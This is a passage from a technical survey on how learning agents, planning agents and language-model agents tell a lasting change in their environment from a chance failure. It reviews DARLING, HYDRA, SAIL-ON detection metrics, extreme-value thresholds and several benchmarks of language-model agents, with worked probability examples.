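In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) also report an error in the proof of MASTER's guarantee. The proof treats certain random draws as independent of when a restart happens, although those draws help determine the timing. They know of no way to repair the proof.

Their alternative, DARLING, handles tasks that consist of many episodes. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm most of the time, but at regular intervals it inserts a probing episode in which it chooses every action at random. It uses the results only to look for changes, not to train the learning algorithm. For every combination of state, action and step in the episode, it records the rewards and the states that followed, and tests each record for a change in its average. When any test indicates a change, DARLING discards its records and restarts the learning algorithm.

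After *k* − 1 restarts, the share of probing episodes is

√(*kSAH*)/(2√*T* log² *T*),

where *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps in an episode and *T* the number of episodes. The share increases after each restart, because restarts suggest that the world changes often. As with the gripper trials, the best share depends on the square root of how frequent changes are.

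With *N* changes, DARLING's regret grows in proportion to √(*SAH*³*NT*), apart from logarithmic factors. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. DARLING's guarantee assumes that changes are far enough apart for the tests to gather data, and that random actions reach every state with at least some minimum probability. The second condition can be hard to meet. If a robot must choose correctly between two actions ten times to reach a part, random actions will get it there in only one episode in 1,024 on average.

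DARLING was compared with MASTER and other algorithms in ten simulated tasks, with 50,000 episodes and up to 659 changes on average. It earned the most reward whenever the changes were abrupt, even though almost all the tests didn't meet the conditions of its guarantee. Total reward alone doesn't show how many changes DARLING detected.

The schedule can probe too rarely to be useful in a short run. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps per episode, the formula gives about one probing episode in every 3,700 before the first restart, or about 14 in a run of 50,000 episodes. These would provide 70 observations for 200 combinations of state, action and step. Unlike MASTER, DARLING monitors the right data, but both methods' guarantees describe what happens in very long runs.

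### When testing is costly or unsafe

Every test takes time the agent could have spent on its task, and some tests cause damage. Gerogiannis and colleagues list clinical treatment planning among the applications of learning in changing environments. There, a probing episode would mean choosing a patient's treatments at random.

An agent can test less often when it has good reason to think that nothing has changed. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) describes a version of Shiryaev's procedure that takes observations only when the probability that a change has occurred is above a lower threshold. Between observations, this probability rises at a pace set by the hazard rate.

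Suppose an idle gripper's pads have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, and the robot tests them with a grasp when the probability that they have failed reaches 1%. The first test comes after about 100 steps. If the grasp succeeds, the probability drops to 0.56% and the robot waits about 45 more steps before testing again. If the grasp fails, the probability rises to 4.8% and the robot tests again at once.

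Banerjee and Veeravalli also developed a form of CUSUM that skips some observations and doesn't need a hazard rate. With a fixed limit on the share of observations it takes before the change, its detection delay approaches that of ordinary CUSUM as false alarms become rare. It did much better than choosing which observations to skip by coin toss.

Carefully choosing when to test doesn't make each test safer. If the gripper might drop a glass container, the robot could test its grip on light, unbreakable parts instead, but each test would give much less evidence of wear. If it holds 99% of these parts with sound pads and 98% with worn ones, it would need about 1,800 tests to gather as much evidence as 14 grasps of ordinary parts provide. Pulling on a fixed bar fitted with a force sensor could be safe and informative, but the robot would have such a bar only if its designers had expected the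 pads to lose their grip.

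## How well have open-world planning agents detected novelty in tests?

A planning agent searches for a sequence of actions that its model predicts will reach a goal. The search gives the agent a predicted state for each step, which it can compare with what it observes as it carries out the plan. Researchers in goal-driven autonomy, a design for planning agents, call this comparison discrepancy detection. When the predicted and observed states differ, the agent looks for an explanation and decides whether to change its goal. For example, a robot that expects to be holding a part but finds its gripper empty might infer that the part fell into the bin, and adopt the goal of picking it up again.

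An agent's observations can differ from its model's predictions even when the model is right. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* that planners usually respond to a failure by making a new plan or repairing the old one. Both responses are based on the assumption that the model is accurate enough and that a noisy reading or a rare event caused the failure. If the model itself is wrong, the new plan may fail for the same reason as the old one.

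### HYDRA's mismatch score

Mohan and colleagues built HYDRA, a planning agent that can also revise its model. After each episode, it simulates its plan and measures how far the observed states were from the simulated ones:

*C* = (1/*n*) × the sum over *i* of *γⁱ* × |observed state *i* − simulated state *i*|.

Here *n* is the number of states, and *γ*, which is between 0 and 1, gives later states less weight because small errors build up over the course of a plan. If *C* exceeds a threshold, HYDRA searches for changes to numbers in its model, such as the strength of gravity, that would bring *C* back below it.

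The designers set the threshold by hand for each of three test environments. It is 0.009 in CartPole++, a three-dimensional version of CartPole. In PogoStick, a crafting task based on Minecraft, the threshold is 2, and the score mainly counts objects that the simulation did not predict. In Science Birds, a version of *Angry Birds*, the threshold is 10, and the score adds 50 for each pig whose survival the simulation predicted incorrectly, plus the error in the bird's predicted maximum height.

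One wrongly predicted pig is therefore enough to exceed the threshold, although shots in Science Birds often miss by chance. So in this game HYDRA ignores high scores until they have occurred on more than three levels in a row. Suppose that chance causes a high score on 20% of ordinary levels, and that a novelty raises this to 80%. Responding to every high score would give a false alarm every five levels on average. Waiting for four in a row would give one about every 780 levels, and would take about seven levels to detect the novelty.

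HYDRA's score measures how far the outcome was from the prediction, not how improbable it was. HYDRA's planning language describes a deterministic world, so its model can't represent a gripper that succeeds 90% of the time. Mohan and colleagues count a change in the odds as a novelty, but HYDRA could notice such a change only if it made mismatches more frequent. In PogoStick, the number of logs a tree yields is random, and the model always predicts the maximum. HYDRA makes a new plan whenever it gets too few logs.

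The published tests of HYDRA's mismatch score mostly measure how well the agent recovered. After the cart in CartPole++ became ten times heavier, HYDRA's performance fell to about 40% of the maximum, then returned to nearly 100% in as few as six episodes. A reinforcement-learning agent that kept training was still at about 40% after 300 episodes. When gravity doubled, HYDRA performed almost as well as before and never tried to repair its model. Gravity has little effect on a pole that the agent keeps nearly upright, so the change left little evidence.

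HYDRA can also repair the wrong part of its model. In *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023), each test on ordinary CartPole changed two quantities at once, such as gravity and the length of the pole, but each of the two example repairs altered only one quantity. A repair has to bring the score below the threshold, and several repairs may do that.

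Another HYDRA monitor flags unfamiliar objects in Science Birds. It was reliable except that it misclassified a new orange bird as a familiar red one, which did not stop the agent from playing. HYDRA also has a monitor that predicts the reward for each shot and measures the error. Mohan and colleagues tested it on nine novelties. For four of them, its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.91, with the highest figure for birds that gravity no longer affected. For the other five, including a storm and a new type of block, it was at most 0.55, barely better than chance.

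### How SAIL-ON scores an alarm

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme gave HYDRA and other agents a common test. In each trial, an agent plays a series of episodes, and at some point the evaluators introduce a novelty that lasts until the end of the trial. The agent doesn't know when the change will come or what it will be. After every episode, the agent reports the probability that the world has changed, and a probability above its chosen threshold counts as an alarm. The agent can learn during a trial, but the evaluators reset it before the next one.

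Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, define three measures of detection:

- The share of correctly detected trials, in which the agent raises no alarm before the novelty and at least one after it.
- The share of wrongly detected trials, in which the agent raises at least one alarm before the novelty.
- The average number of changed episodes that the agent treats as normal before its first alarm, counting only correctly detected trials.

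A trial does not count as correctly detected if the agent raises an alarm before the change, even if it later detects the real change. This applies whether the early alarm comes on the first episode or just one episode too soon. Pinto and colleagues chose this rule because ordinary measures of accuracy can reward early alarms. Their trials in Science Birds had 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 changed ones. An agent that declared every level novel would be right about 87% of the time but would have no correctly detected trials.

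The table shows how two agents, A and B, scored on two of the novelties, with 50 trials for each combination. The last row is a calculation for an imaginary detector that ignores the game and raises an alarm on 2% of levels at random:

| Detector | Correctly detected | Alarm too early | Never detected | Average changed levels before alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B, novelty 15 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 8.3 |
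| Agent A, novelty 15 | 84% | 16% | 0% | 8.8 |
| Agent B, novelty 8 | 54% | 0% | 46% | 52.9 |
| Random alarm | 64% | 26% | 10% | 34 |

On novelty 15, both agents scored 0.96 on F1, a standard measure that combines missed detections and false alarms. The new measures show that only agent A gave false alarms.

The first column can be misleading on its own. The random detector beats agent B on novelty 8 in both correct detections and delay, although its alarms contain no information. Someone who knew the length of the trials could do even better by raising an alarm on the 21st level of every trial, which would always be correct and would come after only about five changed levels. The evaluators therefore have to keep the timing secret.

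The periods before the novelty are also too short to measure a low false-alarm rate. Agent A's early alarms in 16% of trials correspond to about one false alarm every 87 levels. Agent B had none on novelty 15, but 50 trials contain only about 750 normal levels, so its true rate could still be as high as one false alarm every 250 levels.

### Why random alarms helped OpenMIND

One team found by accident that the scoring can reward alarms of little value. *OpenMIND*, by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, describes a planning agent that responds to failed plans and unfamiliar objects by forming testable hypotheses. If a new axe appears, the agent might test whether breaking trees with it takes less effort. In Science Birds, OpenMIND also had a detector that the team calls "semi-random", which produced false positives. Removing it reduced false positives, but also reduced the share of correctly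 detected trials. The team concluded that false positives had helped their score because the evaluation was "novelty-biased".

The reason is that in trials like those of Pinto and colleagues, 87% of levels come after the novelty, so an alarm at a random level is usually right. If agent B's detector for novelty 8 also raised an alarm at random on 1% of levels, these alarms would spoil 14% of trials by coming too early. In the remaining trials, they would catch 63% of the novelties that agent B used to miss, so the share of correctly detected trials would rise from 54% to about 72%.

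The random alarm helps only a detector that misses many novelties. Adding it to agent B's detector, which never missed novelty 15, would lower the score for that novelty from 100% to 86%. The alarm would also be useless where novelties are rare. If one arrived every 10,000 levels, the alarm would go off falsely about 100 times for each novelty. An agent tuned to do well in these trials would therefore raise far too many alarms in most real settings.

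Musliner and colleagues also found that an agent can cope with some novelties without detecting them. In Science Birds, an agent that behaved a little randomly would have gotten around certain obstacles, because it would eventually have tried a different shot.

### Setting a boundary with extreme values

An agent that monitors many signals needs to know how large each one gets when nothing has changed. *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that balances a pole on a cart while balls fly around it. The agent predicts the result of each action by running the simulator one or two steps ahead. These predictions are never exact, because the agent receives only rounded positions and speeds. It monitors 64 quantities, of which 21 are prediction errors and most of the others are extremes of position and speed.

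Fitting a normal distribution to each quantity and flagging values more than three standard deviations from the mean can produce many false alarms. The fit depends mainly on common values, so it can be wrong about the rare values that trigger false alarms. Even if the data were perfectly normal, an episode with 64 quantities and 200 steps would involve 12,800 checks, and about 35 of them would cross the limits.

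Boult and colleagues instead modelled only the extremes. They recorded the first 40 steps of 3,000 normal runs, took the 100 most extreme values of each quantity, and fitted a Weibull distribution to them. They based this choice on extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values. The Weibull type applies to values with a fixed limit. Speeds have no obvious limit, but the researchers used it for them too because it worked well enough.

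For a fitted Weibull distribution with location *μ*, scale *σ* and shape *ξ*, the probability that an extreme value is below *x* is

1 − exp(−((*x* − *μ*)/*σ*)^*ξ*).

Setting this equal to a chosen probability *p* and solving for *x* gives the boundary between ordinary variation and novelty:

*μ* + *σ*(−ln(1 − *p*))^(1/*ξ*).

If *μ* is 2, *σ* is 1, *ξ* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.99, the boundary is about 4.8, and only 1% of extreme values should exceed it. The distribution describes the 100 most extreme training values, so 1% is one value, and the boundary lies near the largest value in the training data. The formula is less affected by chance than that single value is, and it can also set boundaries above it.

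At each step, the agent adds up the 64 probabilities from the Weibull distributions. It compares each episode's totals with those from normal episodes, using the KL divergence between two Gaussian distributions, and accumulates the result over episodes, so one crossing does not trigger an alarm. Collisions with balls still caused trouble because they produce extreme values even without novelty. The agent therefore gives less weight to episodes that end early, with what the researchers call an ad hoc correction for repeated failures.

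In tests on novelties that the designers had not seen, the agent detected every change in the balls themselves and in how they moved. On average, it treated 3.8 changed episodes as normal before detecting a change in the balls, and 8.6 before detecting a change in how they moved. It detected only 3% of changes in the relations between objects and 1% of changes in their interactions. Those changes hardly affected its ability to balance the pole, so Boult and colleagues class them as nuisance novelties.

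The agent gave no false alarms in 360 runs, each with 20 to 40 normal episodes. This is much stronger evidence than agent B's lack of false alarms, because it rules out a mean time to false alarm much below 3,600 episodes. A version of the agent that used normal distributions gave false alarms in 28% of runs with changed balls and 23% of runs with changed movements, but it detected the changes sooner, with average delays of 2.7 and 4.9 episodes. Part of the difference between the two versions may therefore come from their thresholds, since a lower threshold shortens delays but causes more false alarms. A fairer comparison would raise the threshold of the normal-distribution version until its false alarms were equally rare, then compare the delays.

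### Bad luck in a noisy simulator

HYDRA's first test environments were fairly predictable. In *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) moved it to two military simulators, where it planned missions for aircraft attacking a radar station guarded by a missile launcher. Actions in the simulators don't happen at exact times, so HYDRA could not compare predicted and observed states step by step. Instead, it compared only each battle's outcome with the one it had predicted.

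In the less noisy simulator, HYDRA detected all six types of novelty every time, with no false positives. In the noisier one, which tested four types, it detected between 94% and 100%, but false positives appeared:

| Type of novelty | Detected | False positives | Battles before the novelty in which the target survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent | 100% | 22% | 22% |
| Relation | 100% | 17% | 17% |
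| Environment | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns are identical, which suggests that HYDRA raised a false alarm whenever a mission failed by chance. If so, its mismatch score did not distinguish bad luck from novelty. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that HYDRA's model did not yet cover all the simulator's ordinary randomness.

Chance also interfered with HYDRA's repairs to its model. After the launcher's range increased, HYDRA corrected the model and chose a new route, but the aircraft still sometimes came within range. Half of the time, both aircraft dodged the missiles. Otherwise, one was lost and the other destroyed the target. The model predicted that both would survive, so each loss added a penalty of 10 to the score, which no available repair could remove. A probabilistic model could have treated the loss as one of two equally likely outcomes.

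### Eight changes in a smart home

Separating change from ordinary variation is also difficult for programs that don't plan. In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues used the SAIL-ON protocol to test a program that infers what a home's resident is doing from motion, door, light and temperature sensors. The program only observes, so its actions can't hide or reveal a change. Their detector, OTACON, learns a probability distribution from normal data, computes the Shannon surprise of each new reading, and looks for a lasting change in the level of surprise, so a single surprising reading should have little effect.

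Each trial covered 200 days, with a novelty starting between days 30 and 50. The table shows results for 90 trials of each type. DDM and IncKS are standard methods for detecting drift. DDM monitors the program's errors, and IncKS monitors the distribution of each input.

| Change | Correctly detected by OTACON | OTACON's average delay (days) | Trials with early alarms: OTACON | DDM | IncKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
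| Extra sensors | 17% | 103 | 0% | 80% | 78% |
| Shifted routine | 94% | 14 | 3% | 100% | 88% |
| Different resident | 90% | 7 | 2% | 96% | 11% |
| Sensors off in one room | 17% | 95 | 1% | 77% | 63% |
| Visitors | 91% | 1 | 9% | 98% | 14% |
| Motion sensors triggered by cold | 57% | 37 | 11% | 92% | 9% |
| Pretended outings | 87% | 19 | 0% | 76% | 72% |
| Faster daily activities | 22% | 48 | 0% | 77% | 71% |

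OTACON mostly missed three changes that had little effect on how well the program worked. It raised an early alarm in 24 of the 720 trials, equivalent to about one false alarm every three years in a home where nothing changes. DDM did badly because the program's error rate varied widely from day to day. With its usual settings, including an error limit of three standard deviations, it raised an early alarm in every trial. The table shows its results after Holder and colleagues doubled that limit and made it wait for 10,000 readings.

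IncKS outperformed OTACON on the motion sensors triggered by cold, correctly detecting 90% of changes compared with OTACON's 57%. It was also slightly faster and had fewer early alarms. The change affected sensors throughout the home, which suits a method like IncKS that reports a change only after most of its inputs have changed.

### Anomalies, repeated changes and lucky diagnoses

Each of these trials introduces at most one novelty, which lasts until the end. An agent therefore never has to decide whether a strange episode is an isolated anomaly or the start of a lasting change. Evaluators could test this by inserting a single odd episode before the novelty and counting any alarm it causes as false. The trials also do not test whether an agent notices when the world returns to normal, or whether it can detect a second change after adapting to the first.

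Few of the tested changes simply make a familiar failure more frequent, as worn gripper pads do. Musliner and colleagues list two relevant additions to OpenMIND as future work: accumulating evidence over several steps, and modelling how often each action succeeds.

The detection measures also don't depend on why an agent raised its alarm. In Chao and colleagues' tests, new enemy aircraft sometimes shot down HYDRA's planes. HYDRA wrongly concluded that the missile launcher's range had grown, and chose a route farther from the launcher. The route also happened to avoid the new aircraft, so the trial counted as a detection and later missions succeeded. If the enemy aircraft had been patrolling somewhere else, the same diagnosis could have sent HYDRA's planes towards them.

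## Do language-model agents tell a changed environment from a chance failure?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then writes its next action as text. It normally has no running sum of evidence, threshold or agreed false-alarm rate. Researchers therefore have to judge it by how long it sticks with a choice that has stopped working and how often it gives up a good choice after bad luck.

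### Two planets whose odds reverse

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave language models a task from psychology. A model chose between two planets 250 times, and each choice won or lost 100 coins. At any point, either one planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%, or both won 50% of the time. They told the model that the better planet could change several times and that even the better one would sometimes lose. The model had to answer with a single letter, without explanation.

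Each model played 200 games in which the odds went through their three states in a fixed order, and 200 in which the next state was random. Where a cell has two figures, the fixed order comes first:

| Player | Losses followed by a switch | Choices of the old planet after a change | Wins in 250 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% / 4% | 19.6 / 27.4 | 84 / 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 24% / 21% | 7.2 / 10.1 | 126 / 136 |
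| GPT-5.2 | 24% / 21% | 7.3 / 10.9 | 120 / 131 |
| Humans | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

After a win, all three models chose the same planet again more than 93% of the time.

Staying after a loss is often correct. Suppose a player thinks there is a 10% chance that its planet has gone from winning 80% of the time to winning 20%. A loss is four times as likely if the planet has changed, so one loss raises the probability of a change to 31% and a second raises it to 64%. This player should stay after one loss and leave after two. The humans switched after half of their losses, so they may have reacted too readily to some of them.

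The number of times the models chose the old planet after the odds changed is better evidence that they were slow to switch. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 kept choosing it for at least seven trials on average, while people left after about three. DeepSeek-V3.2's averages of 19.6 and 27.4 are harder to interpret. The odds never stayed the same for more than 16 trials, so these averages must include trials after the next change, when the old planet may have been a good choice again.

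Wang and colleagues conclude that unpredictable changes made the models more rigid, because all three kept choosing the old planet for longer when the order was random. This is doubtful because they define the old planet as the one that was better the last time the planets' odds differed. In the fixed order, the other planet is always the next to be better. In the random order, the odds can go from favouring one planet to even and back to favouring the same planet, which happens a quarter of the time. A player that stays with that planet is then right, but the measure still counts its choices as persistence. This would also help to explain why the models won more often in the random order.

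Total wins are a poor guide here as well, because the game cut short the periods in which a player was doing well. The odds changed soon after a player had mostly chosen the better planet, but a player that kept choosing the worse one had to wait 16 trials for a change. Choosing by coin toss would win 125 times on average, more than GPT-5.2 won in the fixed order.

The researchers also fitted learning rates to the choices. In the fixed order, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a rate of 0.42 for wins and 0.03 for losses, so it hardly learned from losses. Gemini-3-Flash learned about equally from both, at 0.25 and 0.26, but even a small difference in estimated value made it choose the same planet almost every time. Two models can be slow to leave a bad option for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help the other.

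### Tools that silently stop working

In the planet game, a model could reasonably blame a loss on chance, but other tests rule out that explanation. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three groups of tools for looking up free times in a calendar. The groups did the same job under different names, but only one worked at a time. At certain points in a 90-turn session, the working group changed without any announcement. A call to the wrong group always failed. For comparison, some branches of each session continued without a change.

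The table covers the turns after the second change point. "Focus" is the chance that calls picked at random, one from each period after a change point, all went to the working group. It is an average over all the versions of the session:

| Model | Turns completed, no change | Turns completed, switch to an unused group | Focus, usual instructions | Focus, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
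| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 completed the most turns after a switch despite its low focus, because it often called several groups in the same turn. An agent that does this can finish its work without noticing which group has failed, but it makes many useless calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to choose one group early and stay with it, which worked well or badly depending on the group.

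The added instruction told the agent to reuse the tool that had most recently worked and to switch groups after a failure. It helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro a lot, so both models could follow a good rule for switching even though they hadn't adopted one themselves. But the rule is good only because a working tool in this test never fails by chance. If working tools failed on 10% of calls, an agent following the rule would abandon one every ten calls on average. Ye suggests random failures as a topic for future work.

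### Rules that change without notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could say what had changed. In each episode, an agent handles a series of cases from a field such as finance or healthcare. Each case is a list of numbers, and the agent chooses one of four responses, from mild to strong. A hidden rule uses some of the numbers to determine how much each response earns. Between batches, the agent can make up its own test cases and see what every response would earn.

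Partway through, the rule changes. One of the numbers that mattered is replaced by another, and a third begins to count in the opposite direction. The agent does not know whether or when the rule will change. Just before the change and again at the end, the researchers ask it which numbers matter and in which direction. They compare the two answers with the real change using F1, a score that penalizes both missed and false detections.

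Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest at 63.7%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 47.6% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 44.5%. GPT-6 Luna scored 10.0%. Agents gave identical descriptions before and after the change in 36.3% of the episodes that allowed the comparison. GPT-6 Luna did so in 65.6% of its episodes.

These scores depend on how well an agent understood the rule, as well as on whether it noticed a change. An agent that had never discovered that a number mattered could not report that it had stopped mattering. If an agent understood an unchanged part of the rule better at the end than before, the comparison would count this as a reported change.

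Six of the eight models made clearly better decisions than chance before the change. Their accuracy, adjusted so that random choices score zero, fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. By the last two batches, it was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level.

The rule has no random element, so an agent could have proved that the rule had changed by repeating an old test case and getting a different result. Agents that repeated more old cases tended to describe the change better. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated 16 cases per episode on average and Gemini-3.8-Flash only 10, so how an agent interpreted the results mattered too. When the researchers forced agents to run more tests, the average number of different cases they tried rose from 34 to 54, and accuracy fell by 2 points.

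Agents more often noticed that a new number mattered than that a familiar number's effect had reversed. In 17.7% of episodes they identified both halves of the replacement but missed the reversal, while in 4.1% they identified the reversal but missed the replacement.

An agent that knows a change is coming has an easier task, because it only has to work out when. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds built partly to test this. The agent first explores a world freely for as long as it chooses. It then enters a copy in which one of the rules changes at some point, and must identify the first step at which the change is visible. An exact answer scores 1, a late one earns partial credit and an early one scores 0.

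People did better than all five models tested, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The human score for each problem was a high standard, the 80th percentile of about 20 participants. Each model had one attempt.

The models also restarted the world and waited less often than people did. Restarts made up an eighth of people's actions, and waiting to see what would happen made up another eighth. The two together made up no more than 7% of any model's actions, and Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. Restarting lets an agent check whether the same actions have the same effect, and waiting lets it see what changes when it does nothing. An agent that has done neither has a poorer baseline for detecting a change. Warrier and colleagues also found that some models noticed when what they saw contradicted the rules they had learned, but kept using the old rules. This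 was most common in a different task, predicting hidden parts of a picture.

### Lessons from bad luck

The opposite error is changing course because of a chance failure. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found this error in two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models chose 100 times between two gambles whose odds never changed, and after each choice they saw what both gambles had paid.

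In one task, a gamble usually won 1 point but lost 10 points a tenth of the time. The models mostly avoided the gamble right after a loss, but one trial later they chose it as if the loss had not happened. In another task, chance alone decided which gamble had the higher payoff in each round. Between 87% and 100% of the models' choices went to the gamble that had done better in the previous round, compared with 58% of people's. These models responded to the latest result, whether or not it helped predict the next one.

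Many agents now also write notes for later use, and a note can make the effects of one chance failure last much longer. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured this with 11 models and 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records every night. Each task had two interchangeable tools. A log of several hundred runs showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

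In the most important run, an agent had used the better tool, which failed with a temporary error. A model read an account of this run and wrote a lesson from it, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published system for agent memory. A new session of the same model then received the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and named the tool it would use next. Models named the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when given the lesson, compared with 0.4% when given an irrelevant note instead.

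The same lesson had almost no effect when the last run had been a success, so the combination of the lesson and the reported failure misled the models. Lucky successes did little harm: after the worse tool had happened to work, models given a lesson from that run chose it again in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they were given an irrelevant note.

In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent, one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in these tasks and 18.1 in the others. The worse tool is clearly the wrong choice only in the tasks with this note. In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. If failures are independent, another failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the worse tool's 60.4%.

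Without the statement, the failure could be the start of a fault that will make the next run fail too. A failure is then about 6.3 times as likely if the tool has broken as if it is sound. The worse tool becomes the better choice if the probability of a fault exceeds 28%, and one failure raises it that far from about 6%. A 6% starting probability is high for a tool logged as "stable for months", but it is possible.

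Even so, the lesson should have made no difference, because it contained no observation new to the reader. A reader that mistook it for a report of a second failure would count the same evidence twice, and would then switch tools even if it had thought a fault only 1% likely beforehand. The mistake is understandable, since the instructions described the notes only as coming from earlier runs.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a run with the better one, with either the lesson or the irrelevant note. One of Claude Opus 5.5's lessons reads: "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were misled occasionally. The table gives the share of worse choices after a chance failure for the six models with the clearest effect, along with two attempts to reduce it:

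| Model | ReasoningBank lesson | Writer told to judge the decision | Same instructions after success and failure | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
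| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

ReasoningBank gives the writer separate instructions for failed runs, which are to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it. These instructions give the writer little opportunity to conclude that the agent did nothing wrong. One remedy is to add a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time. Another is to use the same instructions whatever the outcome and allow the writer to say that nothing needs to change.

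Both remedies work like a higher threshold, and Nakayashiki tested them only on chance failures. If the tool had broken, a writer with permission to recommend no change might have kept the agent using it longer. The experiment also covers only a single note that a model read once, and the models named a tool without running it.

### Noticing a problem without finding its cause

An agent that notices a failure has to work out what the failure means before it can respond well. Singh and colleagues measured these steps separately in their terminal agents. They altered tasks that an agent had already solved, so that the old solution failed but another still worked.

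On the largest of three sets of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% when the tasks were altered. Success on the original tasks did not predict success on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini had a higher success rate than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5% to 92.7%) but a lower one on the altered versions (61.9% to 74.7%).

A language model then went through the records of the altered tasks to judge how far each agent had got:

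| Share of runs in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized that something was different | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models noticed the change equally often, but Grok-4.20 found the cause much less often. Weaker models were more likely to repeat an approach that had just failed. Trying again is sensible if the failure may have been a passing glitch, but a second identical failure is evidence that it was not. Further attempts, such as trying a third or fourth time to write to a read-only folder, provide almost no new information.

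When the researchers added a description of the change to the task's instructions, agents recovered between 59% and 82% of the lost performance, or 71.7% on average. The agents then no longer had to notice or diagnose the change, so the result doesn't show which of the two had caused more of the loss. The rest of the loss came from tasks that agents failed even when they knew what was different.

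Training on altered tasks also helped. Ordinary training on terminal tasks raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones. Success on altered tasks reached 29.5% when half of the training tasks were altered versions of the other half, and 37.9% when the model also had to label each action during training as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. That was still 26 percentage points below its success rate on original tasks.

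In these tests, the environment had already changed when the run began, so it contradicted an expectation the model already had. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changed the environment during the task. For instance, a flight's price might go up while the agent was booking it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4% of the 227 tasks.

Hui and colleagues compared successful runs with failed ones and found that some agents kept acting on out-of-date information, while others saw an error but wrongly attributed it to chance or to their own mistake. For example, some took a record that no longer existed for a temporary glitch, or a new regulation for a technical fault. The paper gives examples of these misinterpretations but does not count them, so they may explain only a small part of the failures.

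### Writing down rules that can be withdrawn

An agent can also keep its picture of the world outside the language model, as a list of rules to check against what happens. In *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), each rule gives the expected effect of an action under certain conditions. The agent may use a rule only after the rule has held in several separate tests. When a prediction fails, the agent narrows the rule or withdraws it, and may run an experiment to find a replacement.

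An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 and a set of learned rules played 40-episode series of a puzzle with a locked door and three keys. After episode 20, a different key opened the door, and the agent got no notice of the switch. In the hardest version, the agent succeeded in 62% of episodes before the switch and 95% after it, while the model without the rules never succeeded. In an easier version, the rules raised success after the switch from 50% to 78%.

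A key either fits or it doesn't, so a few counterexamples are enough to discard a rule about keys. But a gripper with sound pads still fails about one grasp in ten, so the agent would keep discarding and relearning the rule that the gripper lifts whatever it grasps. The paper acknowledges that random effects would require statistical tests instead of counts. In practice, each rule would need a probability and a change detector such as CUSUM.

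### Few tests contain both luck and change

To find out whether an agent can tell the two apart, a test has to include both:

| Test | Lasting change | Random outcomes | Most capable models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet game | Many | Yes | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash |
| AutumnBench | One | In 17 of 43 worlds | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
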